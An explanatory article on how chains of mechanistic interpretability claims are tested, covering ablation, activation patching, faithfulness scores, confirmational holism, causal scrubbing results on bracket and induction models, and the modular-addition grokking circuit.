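# How chains of mechanistic interpretability claims are validated

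## Chains of claims and why their links are hard to test one at a time

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Developers design the training process but don't write the computation the network learns, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses.

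A published finding is therefore usually a chain of claims, or links, in which later links presuppose earlier ones. The researchers claim that certain parts are the right ones to look at, that a few of them matter for some behaviour, that each has a particular job, that they pass information to one another, and that together they carry out an algorithm a person can follow. A link test targets one link on the assumption that the others hold, while the outcome of a whole-chain test depends on all the links together. Both kinds of test also rest on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the experimenter's intervention removed only the information it was meant to remove.

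Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that separate methods applied one by one do not explain how a whole system works. They say researchers should therefore study complex networks as the life sciences study organisms, by combining decomposition, localisation and experimental manipulation.

### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the model makes that token more probable. Between input and output, the model represents each token position as a long list of numbers, which it changes in successive stages called layers. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word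 "neuron" for any single entry in such a list.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a phrase can copy information from a word near the beginning. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test model, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and twelve MLP layers. Each component feeds every later one, and *MechRL* (2026) puts the number of these connections at roughly 32,000.

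A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that its discoverers say produces a given behaviour. The unit, meaning the part of the network that a claim is about, can be a whole component, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed combination of many neurons' values. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, almost at right angles to the others.

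A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers also use the word for the internal part that does the representing, and so conflate what a network represents with where it does so. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into units. If they are right, researchers have to justify their choice of units by the explanations and predictions it makes possible, because there is no single correct choice to discover.

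### An invented chain with five links

In an invented example, a language model given the text "The keys to the cabinet" assigns "are" a higher logit than "is". After some experiments, a team publishes five claims.

1. Unit: attention heads are suitable parts to describe, and one direction in the residual stream represents whether the subject is plural.
2. Location: two heads, one in layer 3 and one in layer 7, account for the choice between "is" and "are".
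3. Role: the layer-3 head copies the number of the subject noun to the end of the phrase, and the layer-7 head raises the logit of the matching verb.
4. Connection: the layer-7 head gets the number from the layer-3 head and from nowhere else.
5. Algorithm: the network locates the subject, carries its number forward and selects the verb form that agrees with it. This is the high-level hypothesis, the human-readable procedure that the network is supposed to carry out.

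Each of the five claims depends on its own auxiliary assumptions, though all five may sound equally factual. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists such assumptions for the field's main methods, and many of them apply here.

Evidence for the unit link would show that the direction tracks plural subjects. It would rest on the untested assumptions that the same activations cannot be divided into directions equally well in many other ways, and that this direction does not split into finer ones with separate functions. Lin and Liu name both assumptions for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

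To test the location link, a researcher disables the two heads and checks how the model's choice of verb changes. In doing so, the researcher assumes that no dormant parallel route takes over when the heads are disabled, and that the difference between two logits is a good measure of the behaviour. Tests of the role link depend heavily on the choice of prompts. If the plural sentences in the test set also happen to be longer, a head that tracks sentence length will look like one that tracks grammatical number.

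Testing the connection link requires an intervention that affects only its target. Testing the algorithm link requires everything the earlier links require, and assumes that the match between the algorithm's steps and the network's parts survives intervention and is not an artefact of the search for a match. It also requires prompts on which the candidate rules give different answers. "The keys to the cabinet" can separate agreement with the subject, which selects "are", from agreement with the nearest noun, which selects "is", but "The keys to the cabinets" cannot, because both rules select "are".

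### Ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence for such links comes from interventions on a running network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why observation is not enough, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, the researcher can conclude that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. This result is stronger, but it does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

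The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activation to remove the information it carries. Researchers have to choose the replacement value. In the invented example, suppose one number in the output of the layer-3 head is 7 after plural subjects and 3 after singular ones. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, which is 5 if half of them have plural subjects. Resample ablation replaces it with the value from another prompt, such as the 3 from "The key to the cabinet".

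*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to treat it as neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that a zeroed activation typically lies outside the distribution of activations that occurred in training. The mean, 5, lies within the usual range, although the head never produces it in this example. Only the resampled value, 3, actually occurs, which is why *The Hydra Effect* regards resampling as probably the most principled choice. Mean ablation also measures the effect of an average activation, whereas resampling over many prompts measures the average effect of many activations, and these can differ because the network is nonlinear.

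*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is an English phrase that still lacks its verb, the information that a verb should come next is the same in all of them, so it survives the ablation. This lets researchers isolate a narrow task from general grammar, but it also means that what they remove when they ablate a head depends on the prompts they chose.

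Activation patching copies a part's activation from one run of the network into another and measures the change in output. Resample ablation is patching with the aim of destroying information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation, such as an MLP layer's output, with the saved Louvre value, and lets the computation continue. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the patched layer carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows where the information matters. Using an Italian version of the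 Colosseum prompt instead of the Louvre prompt would locate the parts that deal with the prompt's language.

Patching can also be done in two directions. Noising inserts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run, to test which parts are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts normal activations into a run on the altered prompt, to test which parts suffice to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. For example, two parts, A and B, might feed a third. If the behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising only one does no damage, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who uses only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these two cases.

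Either-or arrangements occur in real models. When researchers ablate certain heads, backup heads that normally contribute little to the task take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that this compensation replaces about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The location link of the invented chain could therefore be true and still look weak when tested by ablation.

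Ordinary patching can't isolate the connection link, because changing an activation alters the input of every later component. Path patching sends the copied activation to only one chosen component, so researchers can distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, a head affects the output only through a second head. In the second, the head affects the output directly, while a second head amplifies or dampens the signal.

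### The faithfulness score

To test a circuit as a whole, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely the result reproduces the behaviour of the full network under that intervention. A common normalised version, which appears in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

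where $m$ is some measure of the behaviour, averaged over prompts. A run with everything ablated scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

Suppose that in the full model the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4.0 on average. This gap falls to 1.0 with every component ablated, and to 3.4 with everything except the two-head circuit ablated. The circuit's score is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80. Some researchers skip the subtraction and report the circuit's gap as a percentage of the full model's, which here gives 85%. On that scale, an empty circuit would score 25%.

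Even the normalised score depends on what is ablated in each of the two runs. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the baseline run ablates all attention heads and all MLP neurons, but the circuit run ablates only the MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves every head intact. The intact heads alone could therefore give a circuit with no neurons a score above 0. A score of 0.80 also does not mean that a circuit contains 80% of the mechanism. The score can exceed 1 if the omitted parts normally push the model away from the right answer.

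Miller and colleagues count six choices behind any such score: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which replacement value to use, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made all the same choices. In their experiments, scores shifted considerably with these choices, and they conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. An earlier study of patching, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not assume that a circuit exists independently of the operation that reveals it, so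 it measures effects under removal and under two directions of patching.

A high score also leaves other questions open, such as completeness (does anything outside the circuit do the same job?) and minimality (does the circuit contain parts it does not need?). A more basic question is identifiability, which is whether only one explanation fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them cannot tell them apart, but a magnet can. Similarly, an experiment on a network narrows the possible explanations to a class that fits all the interventions so far, and any member of that class would have earned the same score.

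### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose now that the two-head circuit scores 0.30. Perhaps the location link is false and other heads matter too. Heads may be the wrong units, or the connection may run through an MLP layer that the circuit leaves out. The chain may also be correct, and the replacement values may have pushed the network into a state it never normally enters. Sharkey and colleagues advise researchers in this position to improve either their decomposition or their hypotheses about the parts, but researchers can't tell from the low score alone which one needs improving.

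The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis $H$ yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about instruments, background conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but the failure does not show which. Duhem concluded that one "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in Boge, *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, 2025). The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951, writing that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". Philosophers call this position confirmational holism.

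In a well-known example from astronomy, the outer stars of galaxies orbit faster than predicted from the law of gravity and the visible matter. We cannot tell from this observation alone whether there is unseen matter or the law is wrong. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) uses the case to make another of Duhem's points, that nobody can be sure of having listed all the auxiliary assumptions.

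Errors can also offset one another, so a chain can pass a test even when some of its links are wrong. For example, a circuit that lacks an important head can still score well if the ablation happens to leave that head's information in place.

### The example in probabilities

How much does this matter in practice? That depends on a few quantities, and an invented calculation shows which ones. Suppose each of the five links is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others. The probability that the whole chain is true is then $0.9^5$, or 59%. Suppose also that a whole-chain test is passed by 95% of true chains and by 30% of false ones. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

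$$P(\text{chain} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.59}{0.95 \times 0.59 + 0.30 \times 0.41} \approx 0.82.$$

So a pass raises the chain from 59% to 82%, which is worth having. A fail lowers it to about 9%. The individual links move far less. A given link is true while the chain is false with probability 0.90 − 0.59 = 0.31, and chains of that kind fail the test 70% of the time, so

$$P(\text{link} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.59 + 0.70 \times 0.31}{0.05 \times 0.59 + 0.70 \times 0.41} \approx 0.78.$$

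The probability that each of the five links holds drops from 90% to 78%. The researchers now know that something is very probably wrong, but they have no more reason to suspect the role of the layer-3 head than the choice of units.

The result depends heavily on how often false chains pass. If 80% of them do, a pass raises the probability that the chain is true only from 59% to 63%. A faithfulness score does not show what share of false chains pass. Researchers can partly estimate that share with a null baseline, the score that a method achieves where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics may validate structure that does not differ meaningfully from such baselines. But a null baseline is little help in estimating how often a chain with four true links and one false one would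 pass, and this kind of error may be more common and harder to catch.

### Independent support for single links

Scientists' standard answer to Duhem and Quine is to test the auxiliary hypotheses elsewhere. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes how physicists did this when they discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. They used the same auxiliary hypotheses to compare the rival theories, and they tested each auxiliary under multiple conditions. Some of these tests took place long before the collider existed, and others used redundant measurements during the experiment.

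In the invented example, separate evidence changes the picture after a failure. Suppose that the whole-chain test (the stricter version, which 30% of false chains pass) has come out negative, but that other experiments have put four of the links practically beyond doubt. The blame then falls on the fifth, whose probability drops from 90% to 39%:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.10} \approx 0.39.$$

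Testing links separately also helps before any whole-chain test. If those tests raise the probability that each of the five links is correct from 90% to 99%, the probability that the whole chain is correct rises to 95%, which is higher than it would be after passing a whole-chain test alone.

Boge reports this answer to holism but argues that it misses a deeper version of the problem. A hypothesis implies each of its parts, so it can never be more probable than its least probable part. If four links in a chain are certain and the fifth stays at 90%, the probability of the whole chain cannot exceed 90%, however well the chain performs. Boge then argues that some hypotheses have parts that no experiment can support separately. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, for example, imply that certain fields exist and also state how those fields relate to one another. The claim that the fields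 exist predicts no measurement on its own, and neither does the relation without some account of what it relates. Testing auxiliaries in other experiments does not help, because the parts that cannot be tested separately belong to the hypothesis itself. Boge holds that the success of the whole hypothesis can raise the probability of such a part only if no rival hypothesis without that part does at least as well on the same evidence, and he thinks that such rivals typically exist.

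Some links in an interpretability chain resemble his example. "The layer-3 head copies the subject's number" predicts little unless heads are sensible units and the copied number has some later effect. But Boge restricts his argument to general and substantive hypotheses, and accepts that it may not apply to claims about a particular set of phenomena. A claim about one behaviour of one network seems to be of this narrower kind. Its parts are also unusually open to experiment, since a researcher can overwrite any activation, rerun the same input as often as needed, or build a small network whose mechanism is known in advance. It therefore seems too strong to conclude from Boge's argument that links cannot be supported individually.

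His condition about rivals is still a useful check on individual results. If the nearest-noun rule passes the same whole-chain test as the agreement rule, passing that test doesn't support the claim that the network locates the subject.

The standard answer also requires the separate pieces of evidence to be independent. A team that finds two heads by mean ablation, and then confirms them by mean ablation on the same prompts, relies on the same auxiliary assumptions both times. If those assumptions are faulty, the two results can agree even though the link is false.

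## Matching brackets and induction: testing a hypothesis by resampling activations

The usual faithfulness score tests which parts of a network matter, but not what they do. A researcher who keeps the two heads of the invented circuit and ablates everything else cannot tell whether the layer-3 head carries the subject's number or the length of the sentence, because the head stays intact either way. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a method that also tests claims about what happens inside a circuit. The researcher starts from a whole chain of claims and works out which activations could be swapped for others without changing the behaviour if every claim were true. The researcher then makes all these swaps at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

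In the invented example, if the layer-3 head carries only the subject's number, its output on "The keys to the cabinet" should be interchangeable with its output on any other phrase with a plural subject, however long. If the head instead tracks length, many of these swaps will make the model worse at choosing between "are" and "is".

### How the algorithm chooses the swaps

A hypothesis in this method has three parts. The first is a graph of the network's computation, in which nodes are calculations and arrows show which results feed into which. The second is a smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The third is a correspondence that matches each interpretation node to a network node. The hypothesis implies that any network node without a match is irrelevant. The test requires only that when two inputs give the same value at an interpretation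 node, their activations at the matching network node are interchangeable, whatever those activations look like.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and should output "true" or "false". According to the hypothesis, node A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, node B tests whether the second is, and node D outputs "true" if either test succeeds. The third number and a further node, C, are irrelevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7) and the correct label is "true". The algorithm works backwards from the output:

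1. D should be true for this input, so the algorithm picks another input at random for which D should also be true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be true. The algorithm picks a new input that agrees on this, say (4, 1, 9), and gives A its first number, 4.
3. B should be false, since 0 is not greater than 3. The algorithm picks another input that agrees, say (2, 3, 6), and gives B its second number, 3.
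4. All other numbers that reach A and B, and everything that reaches C, come from further random inputs.

The network then computes A from a 4, B from a 3 and C from noise, and passes the results to D. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "true", which matches the label of the original input. But suppose A instead tests whether the first number is greater than 4. A would give the correct result for the 5 and the 8, but it gives "false" for the 4, and the network's answer is wrong. The algorithm repeats this for many random draws and averages the results.

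Each path from input to output can receive a different input, so a single run may combine dozens of inputs. The swaps are resample ablations. The full write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, adds an example in which resampling a module gives a different result from zeroing it. A network normally relies on module 2 but has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2's output is zero. Zeroing module 2 barely affects performance, so the module looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the network a nonzero but misleading signal from module 2, and performance drops.

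### Loss recovered

The team usually measures behaviour by the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions that is especially high for confident errors. It converts the loss after all the swaps, the scrubbed loss, into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The formula has the same form as the faithfulness score, so a hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged. The result can be negative, and Chan and colleagues warn that it means little as a fraction. It is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses about the same network on the same data.

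### The bracket classifier

The team first applied the method to a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. The team had already studied this network informally and believed it relies on two checks. Two "counting heads" check that the string begins with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A "nesting head" reads from right to left and checks that every opening bracket has a partner. The string "())(" passes the counting check but fails the nesting check.

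The baseline was the network's loss when the team randomly shuffled the correct labels, 4.30. Its normal loss was 0.0003. In the first version of the hypothesis, the counting heads only compared the two totals, and this version recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score to 93%. The first version was wrong about what two of the three heads do, but its score gave no clear sign of an error because the two properties go together in most strings, so most of the swaps were harmless. Redwood Research lists as a general limitation that the method can't distinguish a detector of one property from a detector of another if the two properties coincide on the dataset.

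The team then added two claims about how the heads get their information. The first was that a first-layer head computes the proportion of opening brackets and writes it along one direction in the residual stream, where the counting heads read it. With this claim alone, the score was 88%. The second was that the nesting head reads the result of a check at every position. With that claim alone, the score was 84%. With both, it was 72%. The losses roughly added up (12 and 16 points separately, 28 together), so the whole-chain result seems to be the sum of two moderate errors, with no sign that the links interfere with one another.

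The 72% score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It comes from a scrubbed loss of 1.22, with shuffled labels as the baseline. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which the formula converts to a score of 87%. If this constant guess were the baseline instead, the full hypothesis would score about −113%. The authors acknowledged the comparison in a comment and said they should have included it. They still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each of its mistakes adds a lot to the loss. They expected that with a simple recalibration of its outputs, the scrubbed network would do much better than the constant guess, which is plausible.

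### Induction in a two-layer model

The second application concerned induction, in which a model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", a model can predict "ley" by looking up what followed "Durs" before. The team studied a language model with two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP layers. They identified two heads in the second layer that behave this way.

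An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that position, and what it copies from there is called the value. The standard account of induction makes a claim about each of the three:

- the query comes only from the current token, here "urs" (the model splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley");
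- the key at "ley" comes only from a first-layer head that copies the preceding token, so it marks "ley" as the token that came after "urs";
- the value comes only from the token "ley" itself.

These are connection links. The hypothesis specifies which routes carry the relevant information, but little about its form. *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests the three claims one at a time and then together, on web text ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text, rather than shuffling labels, raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages are therefore relative to this gap of 0.053 and aren't comparable with the bracket scores.

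The standard account recovered 35%. Tested separately, the claims about value, key and query scored 90%, 79% and 51%, so the query claim was the weakest. Each of these tests left the other two inputs exactly as the network computed them, so a mistake in the claims about keys or values can't explain the low query score. This largely solves the problem of identifying which claim is at fault.

The team then revised the claims in five steps. First, it let the induction heads use the average effect of all first-layer heads, since these heads often attend partly to the current token and so transform it predictably. Second, it let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one, reasoning that the heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. Third, it left four first-layer heads unrestricted, which raised the score to 91% but made the hypothesis vaguer.

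Three of those four heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Copies of a token all carry the same information in the first layer, so the fourth version treated these heads as if they attended only to the current position. It also restricted the previous-token head again. The last version allowed for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after certain quotation marks.

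| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. Average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Three of them reduced to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
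| 5. Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The last column is arithmetic on the published scores, and it comes within about a point of the joint score in every row. So in this model the link scores almost predict the joint score, as if each wrong claim removed a fixed share of whatever the others left. This need not hold elsewhere, but it shows how quickly moderately good links can add up to a poor chain.

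The team asked some of the researchers behind the original paper on induction heads to guess the standard account's score, and they were roughly right. Specialists apparently didn't regard this simple account as complete. The final 89% also needs some caution, because it is the best result of a search in which the team used the scores to guide its revisions. A test on a different kind of text would be stronger evidence.

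### How a false hypothesis can pass

Scrubbing compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) built examples of this using small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, the experimenter may replace that number at random.

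In half of all runs the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which lowers the program's answer by 2 and happens to correct the mistake, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2,$$

exactly the error of the original program. With a baseline of 6, the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100% of the loss, although the swaps changed the output in half of the runs.

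In a still simpler case, the task is to tell whether two bits differ. The program returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Both answers are wrong half the time, so scrubbing doesn't change the average error. Scheurer and colleagues expect such cancellation mainly where a network performs poorly, because swaps can improve the output only if it was wrong to begin with. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would immediately expose the error in the addition example.

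The bracket experiments produced a related problem in a trained network. The claim about the nesting head first scored 77%. The team then made the claim more specific by splitting the head's input at each position into several terms and drawing each from a different string. A more specific claim permits more swaps, so the test should be harder to pass, but the score rose to 84%. The nesting head responds to any single sign of imbalance, and mixing terms from several strings weakened stray signs that would have stayed intact if all the terms had come from one string. The team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate. Omitting parts that suppress a behaviour can also inflate a score, because the test then overestimates how well the rest of the mechanism works.

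A vague hypothesis can also pass. The hypothesis that the whole network matters, without further detail, permits no swaps inside it, so it scores 100%. Version 3 of the induction hypothesis beat version 5 partly for this reason. Scheurer and colleagues describe a program that tests whether 1/x is smaller than 1/y. For positive numbers this is equivalent to testing whether x is greater than y, so a hypothesis with that single step passes perfectly, although the program never compares x and y directly. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but do not define specificity. They also allow researchers to rewrite the network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs on the data, and call this one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. The rewritten form could be a lookup table, and an explanation of the table would explain nothing about the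 network.

These examples show that false hypotheses can pass, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Scheurer and colleagues also studied an artificial program that adds four digits in a fixed order, and tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The true order had a scrubbed error of 0, and the error grew as the proposed order differed more from it. The method can't test some true hypotheses, because it can only make a swap when the dataset contains a suitable partner. Redwood Research notes that a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with particular names at particular positions.

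### The authors' replies and later use

Chan and colleagues defend the use of average loss by arguing that part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and that researchers would also have to explain the noise if they tested every individual output. In the comments under the post by Scheurer and colleagues, a reader objected to reducing behaviour to a single number. A member of the Redwood team replied that the average is sometimes what needs explaining, for example when researchers want to know why a model does well on a test set and whether it will do well on other data. This is a fair defence of average loss for that purpose, but not for finding out what the network computes, as the addition example shows.

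To counter cancellation, the team proposed having an adversary choose, from the swaps the hypothesis permits, those that give the hypothesis the worst score. In the addition example, an adversary who always inserts +1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and cut the score to 75%. One of the method's authors also regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. In this author's view, it derives one strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one does not establish it.

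A few months after publication, one of the authors conceded in another comment under Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but the actual scores suggested explanations that were only partly correct, and the author was unsure how much those were worth. The author proposed judging explanations by their usefulness instead, for instance by whether they help researchers construct inputs that fool the network.

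Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote in a review under the same post that the main contribution had been negative results, and that these led the team to abandon interpretability research. He saw little follow-up. He also wrote that the method is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his opinion because they are bad. One commenter worried that the method sets too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit. Another disagreed that there had been so little follow-up and listed several uses on very small networks, including one trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

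More recent work has built on the same idea. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The interchange interventions of Geiger's group closely resemble causal scrubbing, but they also check that the output *changes* when it should according to the algorithm. Later axioms for stepwise checking require tests of the individual steps as well as of their combination. At least one validation toolkit, whose documentation includes *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, offers causal scrubbing as one of several methods. Because a single score cannot rule out rival explanations, *ScrubID: Identifiability-Aware Auditing for Mechanistic Interpretability* collects circuits that score almost equally well on a task, including an induction task, and measures how far they disagree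 about which components are necessary.

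## Modular addition and 2-SAT: checking each step and then the steps together

Causal scrubbing measures how swapping activations inside a network changes its output, so it tests the intermediate steps of an explanation only indirectly. For two small transformers, one that does modular addition and one that solves 2-SAT problems, researchers have written out a complete algorithm and compared it with the network step by step.

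### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers, $c$. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

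The team claims that the trained network works in three steps:

1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this at five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves it 14 of the circle's 113 places.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, with two identities from school trigonometry:

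$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

3. For each candidate answer, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and sum it over the five frequencies. The candidate with the largest sum wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a full turn, so with equal weights the correct answer scores 5 across the five frequencies. One frequency would not separate the candidates well. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 places off, almost a full turn, and scores 0.998. Across all five frequencies, the same answer scores only about 1.4.

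For the first link, the team took the weights that encode the input numbers and decomposed them into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

The evidence for the second link comes from the MLP layer. The weights from this layer to the logits make the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions in its activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along these directions. Most individual neurons also fit the account, since a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

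For the third link, the team fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the logits for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The sum had only five adjustable coefficients and explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

These findings are observational, so the team also intervened on the model. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Relative to the unmodified model, keeping only those directions halved the loss, and restricting the neurons to the sines and cosines of the summed angles cut it by 77%.

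These improvements show that the network does not need what the team removed. They also show that the explanation describes a slightly cleaner network than the real one, though the difference matters little in practice because the original loss was only 0.00000024.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how well the network performed throughout training when they kept only the relevant waves at the five frequencies in its logits. This measure began to improve well before accuracy on the test pairs jumped, so the mechanism seems to have formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. This result adds useful support for the explanation because the team had worked out the algorithm from the finished network.

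### The clock and the pizza

Finding that a network arranges numbers in circles is weaker evidence that it adds them by adding angles than it looks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had attention heads that always gave all positions equal weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but they added them differently.

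The algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the value it copies by an attention weight that varies with the input. The second network has constant attention, so it cannot multiply in this way and instead averages the two points on the circle.

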